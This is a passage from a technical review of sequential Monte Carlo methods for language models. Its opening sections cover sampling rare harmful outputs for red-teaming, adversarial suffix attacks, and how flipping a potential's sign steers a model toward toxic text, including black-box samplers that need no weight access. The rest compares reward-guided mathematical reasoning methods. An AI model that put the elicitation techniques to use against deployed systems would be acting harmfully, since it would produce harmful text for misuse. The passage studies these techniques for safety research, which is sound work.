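Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a string of ten tokens to append to a prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 outputs was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts.

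The main result also calls for caution because the reward model that guided the training also decided which test outputs were bad. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model became safer or only learned to avoid that reward model's low scores. The failures were also more common than the one-in-a-million kind that motivates the work. An additional measure covered the worst 0.01 per cent of outputs in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3 per cent in the larger one, shares chosen to roughly match the reward thresholds.

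The result also depends on how long training lasts. With a weaker penalty, the models were still improving when training stopped, and baselines given twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. If the original model rarely misbehaves, q may also find too few bad outputs to learn from.

### When the target is too rare to learn from

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) studied that last problem in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using the small story generator TinyStories-33M. Their potential was a classifier's toxicity probability raised to a power. With a power of 1, rejection sampling accepted about one story in 100, and the accepted stories' average toxicity was only 0.38. With a power of 10, the average rose to 0.91, but only about one story in 1,700 was accepted, which left so few useful examples that the twists trained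 on them were poor.

Their solution is to move the base model towards the target in rounds:

1. Train a twist function for the current base model.
2. Use twisted SMC to generate stories.
3. Fine-tune the base model to imitate those stories, which gives a new base model p₁.
4. Train a new twist function for p₁, and repeat.

Imitation changes the starting distribution, so the potential has to change with it. In the first round the new potential is

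φ₁(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / p₁(s).

Multiplying this by p₁ still gives p₀ × φ, so the target stays the same. Without the correction, every round would count toxicity again and the stories would drift beyond the original target.

Unlike RePULSe, this method resamples unfinished outputs. With each round, the stories came closer to the target in both toxicity and variety, and they beat those from DPO and GRPO, two common fine-tuning methods. Later rounds also needed fewer particles. But the divergence KL(σ‖q) between the target and the twist-induced proposal fell only from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and barely changed in the second, reaching 7.02. Outputs from the target were still typically about 1,100 times as probable under the target as under the proposal.

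The rounds can also make it harder to find a kind of output that the first round missed. If the first stories contain no threats, the new base model learns to imitate them and produces threats even less often.

The stories also reflect the classifier's mistakes. One that it scored at 0.94 for toxicity was about a cute cat named Pinky who liked to spray water with her tail. Kim and colleagues accept such errors because they define toxicity by the classifier's score in their experiment, but someone using the stories to train a safer model could not accept them.

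The experiment steers towards toxic text, so it doesn't show that the method makes a model safer. The method could supply training examples for an approach like RePULSe. In principle, it could also steer towards harmless text when a model rarely produces any.

### Changing the sign

Zhao and colleagues warn in their 2024 work on twisted SMC that "a single sign change" turns a sampler for harmless text into one for harmful text. If r is a harmlessness score, the potential exp(βr) favours harmless outputs and exp(−βr) favours harmful ones, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. RePULSe deliberately uses exp(−βr).

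When a model usually behaves well, though, harmful text is harder to get from it than safe text. In the example at the start of this section, rejection sampling needs 1.03 draws on average to get an answer that the classifier approves, but about 36 to get one that it rejects. SMC is therefore more useful for such a model to someone who wants harmful text than to someone who wants to filter it out.

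With eight particles, the method in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) raised the toxic share of a text diffusion model's outputs from 0.3 to 64.7 per cent without fine-tuning. Choosing among eight independent, finished outputs would have produced a toxic text at most about 2.4 per cent of the time.

In both papers, Zhao and colleagues gave their reasons for publishing. In 2024 they argued that better steering, more efficient searches for failures and estimates of rare risks outweigh the likely misuse, which they expected to come from people with access to a model's weights. In 2025 they acknowledged that q is in a sense trained to be harmful, and that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or released it. Their own models were too small for that. They added that anyone could get a similar result by running ordinary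 reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so the method creates little new risk.

That last argument is convincing when applied to people who can already fine-tune the model, but weaker for methods that need no access to the weights. Madhow and colleagues' sampler, for instance, only needs to draw continuations from the model and score them. A company that offers a model online can limit this kind of misuse by not letting users continue unfinished answers, or by checking the outputs itself.

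## How much does it help mathematics when a reward model guides it?

Sequential Monte Carlo guided by a reward model solves many more mathematical problems than the same language model answering once. But simpler methods achieve most of that gain when they use the same reward model and can generate as many answers. In the studies that introduced the guided methods, resampling scored about one to six percentage points higher than the best simpler method. Another group ran a similar comparison in 2026 and found no consistent advantage.

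In the two main versions, Feng and colleagues use a value function trained for the model that generates the solutions, and Puri and colleagues use a ready-made process reward model (PRM).

### Voting as importance sampling

Weighted majority voting is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal and the reward r as the weight. As the number of solutions grows, the average vote for an answer a approaches

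W(a) = Σ p0(s) r(s), summed over all solutions s that end in a.

Plain majority voting is the case r = 1. If the base model rarely writes a good solution, a few solutions decide the vote, and a second run may return a different answer.

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a given target, the variances of the estimates of W(a), summed over all possible answers, equal the variance of a single solution's importance weight plus a constant that does not depend on the proposal. More even weights therefore reduce the vote's total variance, but they can't correct errors in r.

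The method reduces the variance by resampling unfinished solutions. The base model still writes every step, since nobody can compute the ideal proposal for a whole step. With an approximate proposal, small errors in each token's probability would multiply over a step of many tokens, and one particle's weight could become far larger than the rest.

### Why the score is the square root of the value

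The right score for an unfinished solution depends on the proposal. With an ideal proposal, it is the solution's value V, the probability that the base model will complete it correctly. Feng and colleagues derive √V for the case where the base model is the proposal.

A solution with two steps is enough to see why. After resampling with a score ψ, the openings x follow a distribution proportional to p0(x)ψ(x). A wrong solution then gets a final weight of 0 and a correct one gets C/ψ(x), where C = Σ p0(x)ψ(x) makes the average weight equal to Z. The average squared weight is

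E[w²] = (Σ p0(x) ψ(x)) × (Σ p0(x) V(x) / ψ(x)), with both sums over all openings x.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ p0(x)√V(x))², with equality when ψ is proportional to √V. The average weight is Z for any score, so the same choice also minimises the variance.

For longer solutions, Feng and colleagues work backwards from the end, treating the distribution found at each step as the target for the step before it. The quantity under the square root is then Σ p0(v | x) V(xv), the average value one step later, which equals V(x). The best score is therefore √V at every step. This is only a local optimum, because it minimises the variance of each weight given the next target, not the variance of the whole procedure.

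In the running example, the base model opens with algebra (A) 90 per cent of the time and with a diagram (B) 10 per cent of the time. The value is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The table assumes a very large number of particles.

| Score used for resampling | Particles that begin with B | Correct solutions | Variance of the final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 0.148 |
| √V | 25% | 30% | 0.112 |
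| V | 50% | 50% | 0.148 |

The first and last variances are equal because replacing ψ = 1 with ψ = V swaps the two factors in the formula. Without resampling, the weights are uneven because 82 per cent of them are zero. With V, half of the solutions are correct, but a correct solution that begins with A weighs nine times as much as one that begins with B. With √V, it weighs three times as much.

√V gives the steadiest weights but fewer correct solutions than V. The better choice depends on how one picks the final answer. If the final check is perfect, a single correct solution is enough, so V is better. If the reward model is unreliable, a vote over many solutions is safer, and the large weights under V are a drawback because a wrong solution that begins with A and that the reward model wrongly accepts would count as much as nine solutions that begin with B.

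In an experiment with the Llemma model on competition problems, resampling by √V did better than resampling by V. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance, but errors in the learned values could explain it equally well, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. If the network underestimates a fragment's value by a factor of nine, resampling by V cuts the fragment's expected number of copies ninefold, while resampling by √V cuts it only threefold.

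In one of their examples, the problem is to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made up of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. One fragment divided 21 by 6 and received a value of 0.02 and a weight of 0.27. Another divided 21 by 3 to find the side length and received a value of 0.36 and a weight of 1.37, which made it about five times as likely to survive. Without the square root, it would have been about 26 times as likely. In another example, the network penalised an error less. A fragment that divided 196 by 2, got 98 and labelled the result "not an integer" had a weight of 0.85, compared with 1.10 for a fragment that factorised 196 correctly.

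### Results with a trained value function

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two open seven-billion-parameter models, Llemma-7B from 2023 and DeepSeek-7B from 2024, to write solutions in steps. To train the value network, they had each model write 40 or 80 solutions to every training problem and skipped problems where the solutions were all right or all wrong. They used the contrastive loss that Zhao and colleagues introduced. The network learned from the final answers alone, so nobody had to label individual steps.

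The tests were GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every method except greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, used 240 solutions per problem. SMC generated them in batches of 40. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
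|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 38.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| Majority voting | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Weighted voting, ORM | 78.7 | 43.0 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Weighted voting, PRM with human labels | 73.6 | 43.2 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| Weighted voting, PRM with automatic labels | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
| SMC, then majority voting | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| SMC, then weighted voting | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

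The two majority-voting rows differ only in the resampling, which added 2.8 to 5.6 points, about as much as a good reward model added to the vote over independent solutions. Full SMC beat the best weighted vote by 2.8 points on MATH500 with Llemma and by 5.6 with DeepSeek.

Those last two margins reflect more than resampling, because SMC also weights its votes with a different network. The comparison doesn't include weighted voting over independent solutions with SMC's own value network. The outcome reward model (ORM) comes closest, since it was trained on the same data as that network, but with a different loss.

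A difference of 2.8 points on 500 problems is 14 problems. On a second set of 500, which Feng and colleagues had held back for validation, the lead was 4.0 points with Llemma and 3.2 with DeepSeek. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but it appeared with both models on both sets. Very easy arithmetic left hardly any room for improvement. Full SMC reached 98.9 per cent with both models, against 97.8 and 98.9 for the best weighted vote. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method suits problems that the base model seldom solves.

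SMC also worked on a task outside mathematics proper, in which CodeLlama-7B answered questions about quantities by writing short Python programs. With five solutions per question, SMC with weighted voting got 99.0 per cent of the 200 test questions right and the ORM vote got 97.0 per cent, a difference of four questions.

The fairest test of the sampling rule kept the value network fixed and replaced resampling with one of two searches. The first kept only the best of 40 partial solutions at each step and copied it 40 times. The second, a beam search, kept several. SMC solved more problems than either. Beam search still beat every weighted vote over independent solutions, so part of the gain comes from using the scores before solutions are complete, whether or not the selection is random.

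Weighting by a PRM's scores for whether each step is correct did not help, which fits the earlier argument that a correct step need not be a promising one. A PRM that estimates values gave better guidance, but it had learned how often a different model completes a solution. The network trained on the base model's own solutions did better still. Sequential Monte Carlo beat the baselines with batches of 10, 20, 40 and 80.

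### Particle filtering with a ready-made reward model

Puri and colleagues treat an existing PRM like a robot's sensor. The reasoning steps take the place of the robot's hidden position, and each measurement is a verdict, accept or reject, on the solution so far. The PRM's score r is the probability of "accept". The target is the distribution of solutions given that every verdict is "accept":

σ(s) ∝ p0(s) × r(s₁) × r(s₁s₂) × … × r(s₁…s_T).

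The algorithm resamples after every step, using the softened probabilities described earlier. At the end, the same PRM scores the finished solutions, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest score rather than taking a vote.

The main test used 32 particles and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM with seven billion parameters. The other methods could also write 32 solutions. One, DVTS, divides this budget among separate beam searches so that they can't all get stuck on the same partial solution. The test covered MATH500 and AIME 2024, the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each table cell gives the percentage solved on MATH500, then the number solved on AIME.

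| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 54.4 / 1 | 70.0 / 3 | 79.6 / 5 |
| Majority voting | 61.0 / 2 | 79.6 / 6 | 84.0 / 4 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8 / 1 | 81.8 / 4 | 82.6 / 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2 / 5 | 83.0 / 4 | 86.9 / 7 |
| DVTS | 76.6 / 4 | 82.8 / 5 | 84.6 / 6 |
| Particle filter | 79.3 / 6 | 84.6 / 7 | 87.7 / 10 |

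The particle filter was best throughout, but on MATH500 its lead over the next-best method shrank from 2.7 points with the weakest model to 0.8 with the strongest. With the weakest model, it gained 24.9 points over greedy decoding, while DVTS gained 22.2 without any random resampling.

Thirty problems are too few to settle the AIME comparison. Suppose the particle filter with the largest model solved the same seven problems as beam search and three more. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still solve all three extra problems by chance one time in four. Majority voting solved six problems with the smaller mathematical model and four with the larger one, which gives an idea of how noisy these scores are.

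Puri and colleagues also ran 64 particles on four other models, comparing the results only with greedy decoding. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 26.8 to 59.6 per cent with Llama-3.2-1B, from 69.2 to 83.4 with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, and from 79.8 to 83.6 with phi-4. The weaker models again gained more.

They tried two ways of dividing a larger budget. The first runs the filter several times and carries one particle over from each run to the next. With four rounds of 16 particles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 87.2 per cent on MATH500, slightly less than with a single run of 32. The second runs separate groups of particles side by side. On 100 problems with Llama-3.2-1B, groups of 16 did better overall than a single large group of the same total size. Feng and colleagues' use of batches of 40 may therefore have done little harm to their results.

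### How to combine the scores of several steps

The target above multiplies the PRM's scores. This makes sense if each score is the probability that the newest step is correct given that the earlier ones are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score is instead a value, it already estimates the chance that the finished solution will be correct, so multiplying the scores counts that chance again at every step.

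In the running example, with perfect values, a correct solution that begins with A scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a correct one that begins with B scores 0.9. Solutions that begin with B would then make up 90 per cent of the target instead of half. An imperfect final score makes this distortion worse. A wrong solution that begins with B and gets 0.2 at the end has a product of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is higher than the 0.1 for a correct solution that begins with A, so a higher product does not necessarily mean that a solution is more likely to be correct.

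Products also penalise length. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution gets 0.59 and a ten-step solution 0.35.

Experiments support this reasoning. Feng and colleagues compared the product, the lowest score and the last score as weights for voting. When the scores estimated values, the last score did best, followed by the minimum and then the product. With a PRM trained on human judgements of each step, the minimum was best overall, the product was nearly as good, and the last score had no advantage. This PRM's score for each step is separate evidence about a possible mistake, so using all the scores helps.

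On 100 problems from MATH500, Puri and colleagues tested the same three rules in the particle filter and added a fourth, in which the PRM scores the whole partial solution as a single piece. The fourth rule improved most as the budget grew. It still leaves some repeated counting, because their algorithm never divides by the previous score.

On 100 MATH500 problems, the Qwen PRM guided the filter better than three alternatives, although one of them, EurusPRM-Stage2, caught up at large budgets. The main results may slightly overstate the filter's performance because they use the PRM that did best on part of the same benchmark. Beam search and the other guided methods used the same PRM, so this affects the comparison between methods less.

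### Testing the headline claims

In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Puri and colleagues claim a "4–16x better scaling rate" than deterministic search. This range is based on how many solutions DVTS needs to match the particle filter with eight particles. DVTS needed 32 with Llama-3.2-1B, a factor of four, and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B, a factor of 16.

Such factors look large when accuracy rises slowly with the budget. If each doubling of the budget adds 1.5 points, a 3-point lead is equivalent to a fourfold reduction in budget, and a 6-point lead to a sixteenfold reduction. The budget counts solutions, not tokens or the PRM's computation. The comparison is with DVTS, although beam search did better than DVTS on MATH500 with both mathematical models.

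The abstract also claims that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reaches "o1 level accuracy" with 32 rollouts. The comparison is with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, from 2024. On MATH500, o1-preview scored 87.0 per cent and the particle filter 87.7, a difference of three or four problems. On AIME, o1-preview did better, solving 12 problems to the particle filter's 10.

The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model also passed GPT-4o's 76.2 per cent, with a budget of four. That model already reaches 70.0 per cent with greedy decoding and 79.6 per cent with a majority vote over 32 answers, which uses no reward model. The particle filter used a reward model almost five times the size of the mathematics model. These results are achievements for small models, but they are weak evidence of how the particle filter compares with other ways of using the reward model.

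Puri and colleagues also present a theorem that the weighted particles give an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy under the target. The estimate is the sum of the correct solutions' weights. This sum is an accuracy only if all the weights sum to one, and estimates with normalised weights are generally biased, as the earlier table for the share of B showed. With unnormalised weights, the sum is unbiased but estimates the accuracy multiplied by Z. Neither quantity is the accuracy of the single solution that the method returns.

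Finally, Puri and colleagues compare their filter with the competing method of Feng and colleagues. With DeepSeekMath-7B and 128 particles, the filter solved 75.4 per cent of MATH500, 14.6 points more than the 60.8 per cent for the competing method. Puri and colleagues took the lower figure from the earlier paper because Feng and colleagues had not released their code. The two experiments differ in much more than the sampler. Puri and colleagues used a ready-made generator with a strong PRM from 2025 and returned the highest-scoring solution. Feng and colleagues used a generator fine-tuned for the purpose, trained a value network on its solutions and took a vote. Puri and colleagues describe their 128 samples as fewer than half of the 240 that Feng and colleagues used, but they are slightly more than half.

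### What happened when others repeated the comparison

In a follow-up from Puri's group, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve the particle filter because PRMs are often too confident about early steps. Their broader set of measurements includes the ordinary filter as a baseline. On random sets of 128 problems from four benchmarks, with two Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary filter beat both best-of-N and beam search in four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On OmniMath, the hardest benchmark, it was slightly ahead of best-of-N with the larger model and behind it with the smaller one.

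They also tested the two most recent AIME sets available at the time. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs and over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Base model | AIME | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2024 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2025 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
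| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2024 | 20.2 | 14.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2025 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2024 | 6.0 | – | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 15.8 | – | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2024 | 18.8 | – | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 18.4 | – | 18.6 |

The filter beat best-of-N in all eight rows, which is unlikely to be pure luck. But in six of them the margin was under two points, which is less than a single problem adds to the score.

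Another group's results are less favourable. In a test at Qualcomm, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Frontier*) compared the methods using 32 candidates each and the same Qwen PRM as Puri and colleagues. They used three random seeds for MATH500 and Minerva Math, and five for the competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC23. The averages in the table cover all four benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average | Phi-4-mini-Instruct: MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
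|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.0 | 11.3 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 7.3 | 34.1 |
| Majority voting | 83.3 | 16.7 | 50.2 | 77.0 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Best-of-N | 86.4 | 20.7 | 52.6 | 80.8 | 14.7 | 45.2 |
| Beam search | 86.3 | 20.0 | 52.1 | 81.2 | 16.0 | 46.8 |
| DVTS | 86.7 | 16.7 | 51.4 | 81.5 | 16.0 | 46.6 |
| SMC | 86.7 | 18.7 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 14.0 | 46.1 |

All four methods that use the PRM were within two points of each other on average. SMC was slightly worse than best-of-N with Qwen and slightly better with Phi, and it generated more tokens with both. This experiment used different base models from the earlier one, and its SMC baseline, as Tran and colleagues define it, divides each score by the previous one, which Puri's algorithm does not do. Tran and colleagues were also promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to tune this baseline.

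The earlier baselines may also have been weak. In the test by Puri and colleagues, best-of-N with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 82.6 per cent on MATH500, less than a plain majority vote. Tran and colleagues used the same PRM and the same number of solutions, and their best-of-N scored 86.4 per cent with a general-purpose model that was worse at single answers. The two groups probably scored or checked finished answers differently. If best-of-N made poor use of the PRM in the test by Puri and colleagues, part of the particle filter's lead over it did not come from resampling.

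The same model's score can vary widely between papers. With one answer per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76.0 per cent of MATH500 problems in tests by Tran and colleagues, but 60.8 per cent in tests by Giannone and colleagues, who used a subset of the problems and a deliberately strict answer checker. This 15.2-point gap is slightly larger than the 14.6-point gap, between 75.4 and 60.8, that Puri and colleagues attribute to a better method. Giannone and colleagues similarly compared their improved particle filter, which scored 65.1, with Feng's 60.8.

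Tran and colleagues also counted how often at least one of 32 independent answers was correct. With the Qwen model, this happened for 93.7 per cent of MATH500 problems, but best-of-N returned a correct answer for only 86.4 per cent. On AIME, the figures were 31.3 and 20.7 per cent. So on MATH500 the base model usually finds a correct solution without guidance, and more than half of best-of-N's errors come from not selecting a correct answer that was among the samples. Resampling can't do much about those errors if the PRM that guides it also picks the final answer.

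### Changing the search or the score

Tran and colleagues keep older fragments in a pool so that SMC can return to one it has dropped. They compared SMC with and without the pool. Both versions raise the PRM's scores to a power, and both generated about 17,300 tokens per problem. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SMC averaged 53.8 per cent over the four benchmarks with the pool and 51.1 per cent without it.

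A simpler rule, which at each step continues the highest-scoring fragments from a random part of the pool, did even better. It averaged 54.7 per cent with about 16,300 tokens, two points more than best-of-N with 32 answers, while using a third fewer tokens. With Phi-4-mini, however, the SMC version scored higher, at 48.7 per cent against 47.8.

Raising the scores to a power greater than 1 also helped without the pool. With 16 particles, average accuracy rose from 49.1 to 51.1 per cent, though the solutions used more tokens. Such a power sharpens the differences between fragments, whereas √V flattens them. The two approaches may be compatible, because Feng's network estimated the base model's own chances of success, while a PRM that gives most fragments high scores may need sharpening for resampling to favour the better ones. The best exponent probably has to be found by experiment for each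 score.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) introduces another search method, which accounts for uncertainty in the PRM's scores. The paper tests it on 15 pairs of base model and PRM, with budgets from 4 to 256, but does not compare it with a particle filter. On average across these tests, the best version of the method solved 73.7 per cent of MATH500, compared with 68.8 per cent for the strongest existing method tested. With Llama-3.2-1B and a small PRM, best-of-N averaged 44 per cent, beam search 50, DVTS 52 and the new method 58. So for a weak base model, guidance during generation can add much more than the one or two points in Tran's table.

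*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) keeps beam search but scores each fragment by its estimated usefulness for reaching the right answer, rather than by whether it is correct. With 100 samples, this method reached 78.0 per cent on MATH500 with a Qwen model and 73.6 per cent with a Llama model, ahead of all the other scorers. Several of the other scorers did worse as the budget grew, because a wider search finds more fragments that score well but don't lead to the right answer. With such scorers, extra particles could reduce accuracy.

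Nearly all of these experiments used models that answer without long internal reasoning. Giannone and colleagues give one comparison on AIME 2025 using Qwen3-1.7B, which can answer with or without such reasoning. With reasoning off and answers of up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 16.6 per cent of the problems with a single answer, 26.6 per cent with the particle filter and 28.8 per cent with best-of-N. With reasoning on and up to 32,000 tokens, it solved 35.5 per cent with a single answer and 41.1 per cent with best-of-N.

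## Why do the candidates converge too early, and what prevents it?

Resampling can only copy existing particles, so each round permanently removes some opening steps, and after enough rounds all the surviving solutions share the same ones. If one of those steps is wrong, adding more continuations won't correct it, and a vote among the solutions counts the same early decision many times.

### One ancestor for all

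With multinomial resampling, the chance that two new particles are copies of the same parent is Σ Wᵢ², where Wᵢ is particle i's share of the total weight. This equals one divided by the effective sample size (ESS). With 32 equally weighted particles, the chance is 1 in 32 per round, so the most recent common ancestor of two particles is about 32 rounds back on average. For all 32 particles, it is roughly 64 rounds back. If uneven weights keep the ESS at 4, two particles share an ancestor only about four rounds back on average.

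Systematic resampling and resampling only when the ESS is low both slow this convergence without changing the target distribution. But they help little once a single particle has almost all the weight. Giannone and colleagues give the example of four particles with weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Multinomial resampling produces four copies of the first particle in 85 per cent of runs, and systematic resampling does so in 84 per cent.

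Early convergence affects long solutions more because they go through more rounds. Giannone and colleagues note that AIME solutions tend to have about ten times as many steps as MATH500 solutions.

### One overrated step among eight

A PRM speeds up the collapse when it is confident too early. *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning* (Xu, 2026) reports the case mentioned in the first section, where the PRM gave 0.9453 to the first step of a wrong solution and 0.5156 to the first step of a correct one. The damage from such a mistake depends on how the algorithm turns scores into weights.

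Suppose eight particles have each written one step. One step is wrong but scores 0.95, and the other seven score 0.2 each. The table compares three rules under multinomial resampling. The odds of a score r are r/(1 − r), or 19 for 0.95 and 0.25 for 0.2.

| Weight proportional to | Expected share of the wrong step | Expected copies of it | ESS | Chance that only the wrong step survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
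| exp(score) | 23% | 1.9 | 7.2 | below 0.001% |
| Score | 40% | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.07% |
| Odds | 92% | 7.3 | 1.2 | 49% |

The effect of the exponential rule is mild after one round but builds up if the algorithm never divides by the previous score. Suppose that all descendants of the wrong step keep scoring 0.95 and all other candidates keep scoring 0.2. In a large set with the same initial mix, the wrong step's share grows from 23 per cent after one round to 58 per cent after three and 86 per cent after five. With weights proportional to the score and division by the previous score, it would stay at 40 per cent, because an unchanged score gives an incremental weight of 1.

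Xu compares the PRM to a noisy GPS receiver on a ship in fog. In a simulation with 500 particles, a particle filter tracked a moving target with an average error of 0.46, against 0.76 for the raw sensor readings. The comparison is helpful, but the simulated sensor makes a new random error at each reading, so the errors tend to cancel out, while a PRM rereads the same wrong first step in every later round and may overrate it every time.

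### Which rule does the particle filter use?

Puri and colleagues describe a softmax, the exponential rule in the table, which gives the wrong step 23 per cent. But sampling from their stated target, the product of the scores, would require the second rule, which gives it 40 per cent.

The target and the softmax diverge further as solutions get longer, because the weight in the algorithm is a running product of scores. A solution that scores 0.9 at each of ten steps has a weight of 0.35, while one that scores 0.6 at each step has a weight of 0.006. The target weights the first solution 58 times as heavily as the second, but the softmax weights it only 1.4 times as heavily.

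The later experiments from the same group can't have applied this softmax to raw scores. Its weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so the ESS can never fall below 79 per cent of N. But Giannone and colleagues' remedy takes effect only when the ESS is at most 50 per cent of N, and they report that it did so in 10 to 12 per cent of steps. Their software must therefore sharpen the scores first. The odds rule would do this because it is a softmax over the log-odds.

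The group's library, *its_hub*, by Kai Xu and the Red Hat AI Innovation Team, includes both the ordinary filter and the improved one. Its examples multiply the PRM's step scores. Anyone who implements the paper's formula may get a much gentler algorithm than the one that produced the published results.

### Evidence that scores cause the collapse

Giannone and colleagues measured the PRM's overconfidence on 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems. They estimated each partial solution's chance of success by sampling completions, then compared this estimate with the PRM's score. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker PRM's scores were further off.

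Inflated PRM scores do much more harm when the algorithm weights fragments by odds than when it weights them by the scores themselves. Suppose two fragments succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and the PRM doubles both figures. Weights proportional to the score still favour the first fragment by two to one, so resampling becomes no more selective. Under the odds rule, the ratio rises from 2.7 to 6.

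On AIME problems, the variance of the ordinary filter's weights rose quickly in the early steps. The filter also converged on shorter answers, whereas the improved version produced both short and long ones. In one example, the ordinary filter failed with a 3,200-token answer, while the improved one succeeded with a 5,400-token answer.

Runs with a higher ESS were also more often correct, but this correlation is weaker evidence because it combines runs of the ordinary and improved filters, which differ in more than their ESS.

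### Softening the selection

The remedy, called entropic particle filtering, checks how diverse the particles are before it resamples. One measure of diversity is the normalised entropy,

H = −Σ Wᵢ log Wᵢ / log N,

which is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when one particle has everything. Another is ESS/N. In the example with eight particles, the odds rule gives an entropy of 0.22 and an ESS/N of 0.15. Despite the method's name, its main version uses the ESS, which Giannone and colleagues found responded more directly to a collapse.

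If ESS/N is 0.5 or less during the first half of the steps, the algorithm divides the scores by a temperature τ before exponentiating them:

τ = (N/ESS) × (1 − t/T), with new weights proportional to exp(score/τ).

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. A higher temperature τ makes the weights more equal, and τ falls as the solution gets longer. In the example, with log-odds as the scores, τ starts at about 6.7, which reduces the wrong step's expected share from 92 to 21 per cent. The method also uses systematic resampling, which in this case would keep at least six of the other seven particles. In the second half, the algorithm resamples normally because the PRM has more of the solution to score.

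This remedy changes the target distribution. An algorithm can soften resampling and still keep the original target if it reweights the copies to compensate. In the example, each copy of the wrong step would need about 40 times the weight of a copy of any other step. Giannone and colleagues' formulas do not include this correction. Adding it would restore the PRM's mistaken preference in the final weights, so the method gains accuracy only if the original target was a poor one.

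### Looking one step ahead

In look-ahead modulation, which is optional, the base model writes one more step for each particle before resampling. The PRM scores that step, and the algorithm multiplies the particle's weight by the score. It then resamples and discards the extra steps.

If the continuation of the wrong step scores 0.3 and the others score 0.6, the wrong step's share falls further, from 21 to 12 per cent. If the PRM instead repeats its mistake and gives the wrong continuation 0.95 and the others 0.2, the share rises to 56 per cent. Looking ahead therefore helps when an error in a step becomes visible within one further step.

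The look-ahead idea comes from the auxiliary particle filter, which Pitt and Shephard introduced in 1999. Their filter then corrects the weights for the look-ahead, so its target distribution stays the same. The formulas for the language model version include no such correction, and discarding the look-ahead steps does not replace it.

### Gains by benchmark and budget

On four benchmarks with 128 problems each, softening helped most with the weaker model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the entropic filter solved eight more MATH500 problems than the ordinary filter, raising accuracy from 60.2 to 66.4 per cent. It solved three more on DeepMath, two more on OmniMath and the same number on GSM8K. With the seven-billion-parameter model, it solved at most two more problems on any benchmark and did slightly worse on GSM8K.

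The next table adds the entropic filter to the AIME comparison in the previous section. The middle columns show the percentage of problems solved, averaged with equal weight over the same five budgets. The last two columns show the gain in percentage points from the entropic filter without look-ahead when the average is weighted towards small or large budgets.

| Base model | AIME | Ordinary filter | Entropic filter | With look-ahead | Gain, small budgets | Gain, large budgets |
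|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – | −1.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – | +4.4 | +7.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 | +1.5 | +8.4 |
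| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |

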